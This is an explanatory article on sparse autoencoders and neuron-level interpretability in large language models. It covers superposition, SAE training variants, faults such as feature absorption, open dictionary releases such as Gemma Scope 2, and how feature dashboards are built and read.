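# Clustering and visualising sparse features in large language models

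## What sparse features are and how they are extracted

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which it does through a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. Since 2023, one of their main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large set. Some features match a concept that a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic script, while others match nothing obvious. One SAE can have millions of features, far more than anyone can read, so researchers also label them, sort them into clusters and draw maps of them.

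### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. For each token, it keeps a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer in the model's stack adds its result to that vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector has 512 entries.

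Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token position to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) part works on each token separately and, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), does most of the work of picking out properties of the text. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) writes the MLP as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

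where $x$ is the vector from the residual stream, the $W$ matrices and $b$ vectors are learned weights, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself. A neuron is one entry of $\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$. Its value on a given token is its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for a whole vector at some point in the model, in an MLP or in the residual stream, and an SAE takes such a vector as its input.

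### Why a neuron may respond to unrelated things

A single neuron in a language model can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and is then usually called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells an observer very little about which of the four is present, which limits the obvious method of studying a model one neuron at a time.

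One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. These almost perpendicular directions interfere with one another, so when one property is present, the activations also have a small component along the directions for other properties. If each property is rare, few are present at the same time, so interference stays small and the network's nonlinearities can filter out much of it.

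Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to represent five properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of model with equally important properties and distinguishes partial representation, where directions already overlap and some properties are still lost, from full representation, where every property gets a direction.

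Whether large language models do the same is still an open question. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over to real networks, partly because superposition is hard to measure there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that experimenters can measure superposition exactly in a toy model because they chose the properties, but nobody has the list of true properties for a real model.

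Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding them does not prove that a model uses it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron that responds to both.

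Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still calls superposition a "hypothesised cause" of polysemantic neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right, and each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. One could then try to recover the stock from a big enough collection of activations. This is a classic problem called sparse dictionary learning, and the SAE is a cheap approximate way to solve it. An encoder works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back together. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this form:

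$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, with $D$ entries, and $F$ is the number of features, usually much larger than $D$. For feature $i$, the vector $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights and the number $b_i$ is the encoder's bias. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are, so the feature's activation, $f_i(x)$, is never negative. The decoder adds the feature's decoder direction, the vector $d_i$, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to $f_i(x)$. The vector $b^{\text{dec}}$ is the same for every input. The $F$ features together make up the dictionary.

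Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss small, on average, over a large set of activations:

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature, and the number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Earlier SAEs prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

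With this loss, the SAE learns only from the model's activations, not from its predictions, so a feature's effect on the output can later serve as an independent check on that feature.

Researchers use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for a property that the model itself supposedly represents. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers call the unit a "latent" to distinguish the two. Training is supposed to make the units match these properties, but whether it has done so must be tested by experiment.

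### A small example

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, and a dictionary has three features with unit decoder directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The first two features can rebuild the activation $(3,4)$ exactly, with feature activations 3 and 4. The third feature can also do so alone, with activation 5, because $5 \times (0.6,0.8) = (3,4)$. The reconstruction error is zero both ways, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single feature. Mixtures of all three have penalties in between, so training moves towards the single feature.

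The pair has two active features and the single solution has one. The number of active features per token, averaged over many tokens, is called L0 and is the standard measure of how sparse a dictionary is.

This calculation selects the sparser description, but we cannot tell from it whether the model treats $(3,4)$ as one thing or as two that happened to occur together. Some known faults of SAEs, such as feature splitting and feature absorption, arise because a sparse description is not always a meaningful one.

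The L1 penalty also pulls every active feature below its proper value, an effect known as shrinkage. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the third feature's activation is 4.5 rather than 5, because the squared error rises to 0.25 but the penalty falls by 0.5.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Shrinkage was a main reason for building new versions of the SAE. Four are in common use:

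- **ReLU** SAEs rely on the L1 penalty in the loss to push most activations to zero.
- **TopK** SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models at large scale, keep the $k$ strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK** SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ strongest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that $k$ holds only on average.
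- **JumpReLU** SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature a learned threshold, set anything below it to zero, and penalise the number of active features instead of their strength.

The three directions from the example show why a threshold helps. Suppose the encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. The first feature alone accounts for the activation $(3,0)$, but the third still gets a reading of $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. A ReLU keeps this false reading. Lowering the third feature's bias by 1.8 removes it but also cuts the feature's correct reading on $(3,4)$ from 5 to 3.2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 sets the 1.8 to zero and leaves the 5 unchanged.

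BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens, because some tokens have more to describe than others. Bussmann and colleagues saw a single active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others in one BatchTopK dictionary. The low counts came from the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. After training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to one fixed threshold for all features, so a token's result no longer depends on the rest of its batch. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) counts BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the leading SAE versions, and argues that either will learn wrong features if its L0 is set wrongly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout.

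### Measuring the reconstruction and intervening on it

L0 says how many features a reconstruction uses. Explained variance says how good the reconstruction is: it is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE captures,

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where both sums run over many tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one 1. The two measures pull against each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, varied the weight of the penalty and found a smooth trade-off with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one.

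A reconstruction with high explained variance can still change the model's behaviour for the worse. A stricter test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction and runs the rest of the model. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. Gao and colleagues did the same in GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, and GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common scale, where zero is the model's performance with the residual stream deleted, but deleting it does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

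Researchers also change features on purpose, to see what they do. To set feature $i$ to a chosen value $c$ and leave everything else alone, including the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture, they replace $x$ with

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

and run the rest of the model. With $c = 0$ this is ablation. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main result was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which is what one would expect if the model used the feature to complete words like "let's". With $c$ above the feature's normal value it is steering. Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They found that interesting results usually needed values outside the range that occurs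 in ordinary text. Steering is therefore good evidence that a direction *can* affect the output in a given way, and weaker evidence about its role when nobody is interfering.

### From thousands of features to millions

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 established the method for language models. In September, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with dictionaries half to eight times the width of the stream (256 to 4,096 features for Pythia-70M). In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, concentrating on the one with 4,096 features.

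These models were tiny, and it was uncertain whether the method would work on a commercial one. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live features. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 in which only 7% of features were dead.

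Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) later released *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open Gemma 2 model. In 2025, Gemma Scope 2 extended the work to the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters.

Even the largest of these dictionaries is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text, and they estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

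At one minute per feature, a full-time reader would need about a hundred years to get through 12 million live features. Each feature comes out of training with an arbitrary number, a direction and a record of when it is active, but no name. A program therefore has to give each one a short label before anyone can search for, say, features about deception. Even with labels, a single topic may be scattered over dozens of narrow features in a list of millions, so researchers also group similar features into clusters and lay the whole dictionary out as a map. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did all of this for a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features. They used a language model to write the labels, a clustering algorithm to form the groups, and the layout method UMAP to place the features on a plane. Many of the features concerned programming,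 probably because much of the training text does.

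## Choosing the units to map: neurons or learned features, and which dictionary

Hussein and colleagues mapped the features of an SAE, but they could have mapped the model's own neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Most interpretability tools moved away from neurons because they looked hard to interpret in early studies. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons with better tools and newer models, and got much better results.

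### Neurons reconsidered

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how few units are enough to reproduce one behaviour. They chose subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and the gap between the two scores, $m$, measures how well it does so. Using 300 pairs of sentences, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on $m$. They then kept the top few, fixed all the others at their average activation, and tested the result on 40 new pairs:

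$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average gap when only the kept units $C$ run freely, $m(M)$ is the gap in the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap with every unit fixed. A score of 1 means the kept units reproduce the behaviour. Completeness is the same score computed with the kept units fixed and the rest running freely, and it should be near 0.

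Earlier comparisons often treated the entries of the MLP's output as "neurons". This was an unfair test, because the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ has already mixed the neurons together by that point. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the actual neurons, before $W_{\text{out}}$. SAE features, from dictionaries eight times the width of the residual stream, still did somewhat better under the usual ranking method. The gap closed with RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step of the model with a linear approximation before estimating a unit's effect. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

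This shows that neurons can be as sparse as SAE features on a simple grammatical task, but not that the 200 neurons are readable. To examine readability, Arora and colleagues turned to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question, and from these they selected by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Rescaling a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Because the neurons were picked by hand, this is more an illustration than a test. However, across a set of 50 questions, rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. A map would still be useful for neurons, because Arora and colleagues report that their circuits have too many for a person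 to interpret easily and say that the field needs ways to cluster them.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in current models can be positive or negative.) Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons, in the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

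The 90% figure depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop would see one function that had broadened, while someone who saw only the final list of texts might call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such choices and with how many of the weaker activations are considered. The figure is hard to compare with the low scores from 2023, which came from different criteria and much smaller models.

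Cammarata and others at Goodfire followed up with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron, and a judge model given the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text, so a fairly vague description can be enough to tell the two kinds of passage apart.

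The sparsity result looks weaker on other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it kept an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer. An SAE typically describes a token at one place in one layer with 10 to 150 features. The comparison is rough because the SAE drops part of the activation, but it suggests that a list of active neurons will usually be much longer than a list of active features.

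Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. An active neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description based on the activating texts did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

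In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

### What SAEs still offer

All of this evidence concerns MLP layers. The residual stream has no neurons, only coordinates. No nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so nothing pushes the model's concepts to align with individual coordinates. MLP outputs also lack such a function, and they performed poorly in the experiments of Arora and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation.

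Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model of limited size probably uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more, since it has to carry the results of every layer so far, and superposition in both places would create too much interference. If that is right, the two sides of the debate are mostly talking about different parts of the model, and an SAE remains a sensible tool for the residual stream. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, similarly describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and forecasts that researchers will use other methods for the residual stream and for attention.

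I think the choice should depend on the question being studied. Neurons suit a study of what an MLP layer computes, and SAE features suit a study of what information the model holds at some point. People can now browse both. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting model internals, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

### Which part of the model

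The first decision in choosing an SAE dictionary is where in the model it should come from. Most SAEs are trained on the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. A related network, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe the MLP's computation. A map of residual stream features covers everything that has built up by that layer, while a map of MLP output features covers only what that MLP adds.

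The choice of layer also matters. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. One could map every layer at once, but dictionaries from different layers overlap because the residual stream carries information forward. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) joined single-layer dictionaries to initialise a larger one in *Gemma Scope 2*, they kept picking features from different layers that represented nearly the same concept. For each feature they chose, they therefore excluded its closest match in every later layer. Without a step like this, a map of several layers would have clusters that repeat one concept. Another option is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several layers together.

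### Width, splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary, meaning one with more features, covers more concepts but also divides the old ones more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 features. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three: one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 text that encodes ordinary characters. On a map, a single point becomes a small cluster. The size of a region therefore depends on the dictionary's width as well as on the model, so a crowded region is weak evidence that the topic is prominent in the model.

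Feature absorption is a worse problem, because it makes a feature unreliable. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that detect a word's first letter, a property with a known right answer. One feature seemed to fire on words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead and also carried the first-letter information. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives a similar example of a feature for words beginning with E that misses "Elephant".

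The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that $g$ and $s$ are orthogonal unit directions for "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". The model's activation is $g$ on other S words and $g + s$ on "short". A dictionary with the directions $g$ and $s$ reconstructs both exactly, but needs two features on "short", for a penalty of $2\lambda$. Replacing $s$ with $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ lets one feature reconstruct "short" with activation $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The general feature must then be inactive on "short", which the encoder can achieve with the weights $g - s$, since they give 1 on the other S words and 0 on "short". Training therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its "begins with S" feature misses "short".

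In the same example, the two features are at right angles before absorption, and they fire together on "short". Afterwards, their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but they never fire on the same token. A map based on direction would therefore put them close together, while one based on co-activation would put them far apart. Neither map would show that the S feature has an exception. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the width or sparsity is not enough to eliminate it.

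In a third fault, feature composition, the SAE merges separate concepts that occur together. It may learn one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle", again because training favours fewer active features.

### No correct width

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested in two ways whether there is a right width, at which the dictionary lists each of the model's basic concepts once.

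Moving single features from a large SAE into a smaller one had two kinds of result. Some features improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others were finer versions of features the smaller SAE already had, and could replace them. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and larger ones contain both new concepts and finer versions of old ones.

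Leask and colleagues then tested whether a very large dictionary would reach the basic units. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, treating each feature as an activation to break down. Many features split into meaningful pieces. One for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a large dictionary is not made of indivisible units either. They advise researchers to choose the width that suits their task, or to look for basic units by some other method. For a map, this means that the number of points is a choice the researcher makes, and any finding about clusters should be checked at more than one width.

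Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and a new group of co-authors proposed in 2025, put several widths into one dictionary. They are named after Russian nesting dolls. Training scores the reconstruction several times, each time with only the first $m$ features:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from those features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of widths. In one set for Gemma 4, for instance, the widths are 2,048, 16,384 and 65,536. The sparsity rule applies as usual.

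In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room only for the S feature. If that feature does not fire on "short", the squared error is $\|g+s\|^2 = 2$. If it fires, the error is $\|s\|^2 = 1$. Because the small dictionary lacks the specific feature, training favours firing the general one. This reduces absorption without removing it, and makes reconstruction slightly worse. It also gives a map-maker a rough hierarchy, because the first few thousand features can serve as an overview and the later ones as detail. The widths affect how general the overview is. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release of open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, uses smaller inner widths than the original work to make the most frequent features easier to study.

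### Sparsity

L0, the average number of active features per token, can change a map even when the dictionary width stays the same. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for two Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction left 22.6% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 38 and 18.6% at an L0 of 76.

The better reconstruction comes with many more links between features. A map that joins features active on the same token gets 703 links from a token with 38 active features and 2,850 from one with 76, about four times as many, although the model has not changed. But according to *Sparse but Wrong*, a low L0 pushes an SAE to mix concepts that tend to occur together, which would hide the relations that a co-activation map is meant to show.

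### Tokens, chunks and turns

The SAEs discussed so far describe one token at a time, and many of their features concern spelling, punctuation or particular words. In 2026, two groups tried to describe longer stretches of text.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. Every SAE had 65,536 features and the same training text. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average of the chunk it reads. Their Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which favours the subject matter the two chunks share over their exact wording.

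Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a stable concept, and no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain them. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of features from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. After the researchers removed obvious cue words, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the places where a reasoning text backtracks, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common. Still, about two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features failed the high-level test, so a map of them would also have many uninteresting regions.

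The other approach averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), trained such an SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. One test conversation asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest token-level features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging also reduces the number of feature activations. With an L0 of 50, a token-level SAE produces 25,000 activations for a 500-token turn, and a turn-averaged SAE produces 50.

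Turn-averaged features are less precise than token-level ones. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time with turn-averaged features, compared with 95% with token-level ones, which often name specific phrases. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary ones shared at a lab meeting. For a map, longer units should give clusters of topics and behaviours instead of clusters of words. However, readers can no longer see which word activated a feature, which matters for anyone who wants to follow the model's steps.

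### The open dictionaries

Training a large set of SAEs is expensive, so most people choose among dictionaries that others have released. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a set from Alibaba's Qwen team. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, is older. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* covers Google's newer Gemma 4 models.

| Set | Language models | Place in the model | Features per dictionary |
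|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer: residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat versions | Every layer: residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | 16,384 or 262,144; up to about 1 million for the residual stream at four depths |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Every layer: residual stream | 32,768 to 131,072 |
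| Gemma 4 SAEs | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | Residual stream at selected layers, such as 17 in E2B and 30 in 31B | 65,536 (E2B and E4B) or 131,072 (31B) |

Neuronpedia also hosts a set by Chanin for Qwen3.5 and lists Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The training text for these dictionaries is public, unlike that of Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, so other researchers can repeat the training.

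Gemma Scope 2 is the best choice for studying how a map depends on its settings. At four depths in each model, it offers dictionaries of several widths, each with an L0 of about 10, 50 or 150, and it includes some copies retrained with different seeds. It also uses Matryoshka training. For most purposes, Gemma Scope 2 recommends the residual stream, 262,144 features and an L0 of 30 to 60. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models are less suitable for such comparisons because the narrow ones all have an L0 of 50 and the wide ones an L0 of 100, so a difference between their maps could be due to either width or L0.

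The dictionary also has to match the version of the model. Most of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries come from base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports explained variance of −1008, −268 and −69 at the three layers when the base dictionaries for Gemma 4 E4B were applied to the chat version. At layer 7, the squared error was about a thousand times that of always guessing the average activation. Further training on the chat model's activations raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. But McDougall and colleagues, who also started from base dictionaries for their chat versions, cite earlier work at DeepMind in which most features carried over well. Measuring explained variance on the exact model to be mapped takes little time and would catch a mismatch like the one in Gemma 4 before anyone labels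 features.

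## Inspecting a single feature with activation dashboards

After choosing a dictionary, a researcher next finds out what its individual features respond to. The standard tool is the dashboard, a page that shows the texts that activate a feature, a histogram of its activations, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues published dashboards for their features in 2023, and most later tools follow their layout. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of view essential for studying features and neurons, and introduces a similar one for attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part.

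### Building a dashboard

A program first runs a large body of text through the language model, up to the layer where the SAE sits. The SAE's encoder then turns each token's activation vector into feature activations. On a million tokens, a dictionary of 16,384 features produces about 16.4 billion values. At four bytes each, they would fill 65 gigabytes, but with an L0 of 41, only 41 million are non-zero. The program stores only these, each with its feature number and token position, which takes about half a gigabyte. Storage grows in proportion to L0, so one of the dictionaries on Neuronpedia, which has the same width but an L0 of 83, would need about twice as much.

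The program then sorts the stored activations by feature. For each feature, it counts the active tokens to get the activation density, draws the histogram, and saves the strongest examples with some surrounding text. A good dashboard also includes weaker examples. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each.

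The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens need no text at all. In its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. The program applies the same matrix to the feature's decoder direction:

$$\ell_i = W_U^{\top} d_i$$

The vector $\ell_i$ has one entry per token. Each entry estimates how much one unit of the feature's activation adds to that token's logit, ignoring any effect through later layers. The dashboard lists the tokens with the highest and lowest entries, usually ten of each. Researchers call this method the logit lens. For features learned from an MLP's neuron activations, Bricken and colleagues first multiply the direction by $W_{\text{out}}$ to map it into the residual stream. They also shift each feature's entries to have a median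 of zero, since only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

### Reading one dashboard

Feature 1119 comes from a dictionary for GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model from OpenAI. Its dashboard on Neuronpedia includes the following:

| Panel | Content |
|---|---|
| Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | "terms related to grouping or clustering of items or entities" |
| Label by GPT-4o mini | "references to clusters in various contexts" |
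| Promoted tokens | "cluster" (3.76) and four variants of it (1.96 to 2.79), then "swarm" (1.39), "constellation" (1.31), "grouping" (1.10), and both "node" and "nodes" (1.03 each) |
| Suppressed tokens | Sav (−0.74), Honest (−0.70), Anim (−0.70), Taxes (−0.69) and six others |
| Activation density | 0.009% |
| Text | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages |
| Dictionary | 24,576 features of the residual stream before the first layer |

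The promoted tokens share an obvious theme. The values for "cluster" and "node" differ by 2.73, so each unit of activation multiplies the odds of "cluster" against "node" by $e^{2.73} \approx 15$, ignoring the normalisation step just before the output. The suppressed tokens have nothing obvious in common, and their values are all close together. Bloom and Lin (2024) report in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* that the list of suppressed tokens often makes no sense.

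The promoted list probably shows which tokens activate the feature, although read literally it would mean that the feature makes GPT-2 write "cluster". Before the first layer, each vector contains only the token's embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for that token, and information about its position. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output scores, so multiplying the decoder direction by the output matrix finds the tokens whose embeddings point in a similar direction. These tokens are likely to activate the feature.

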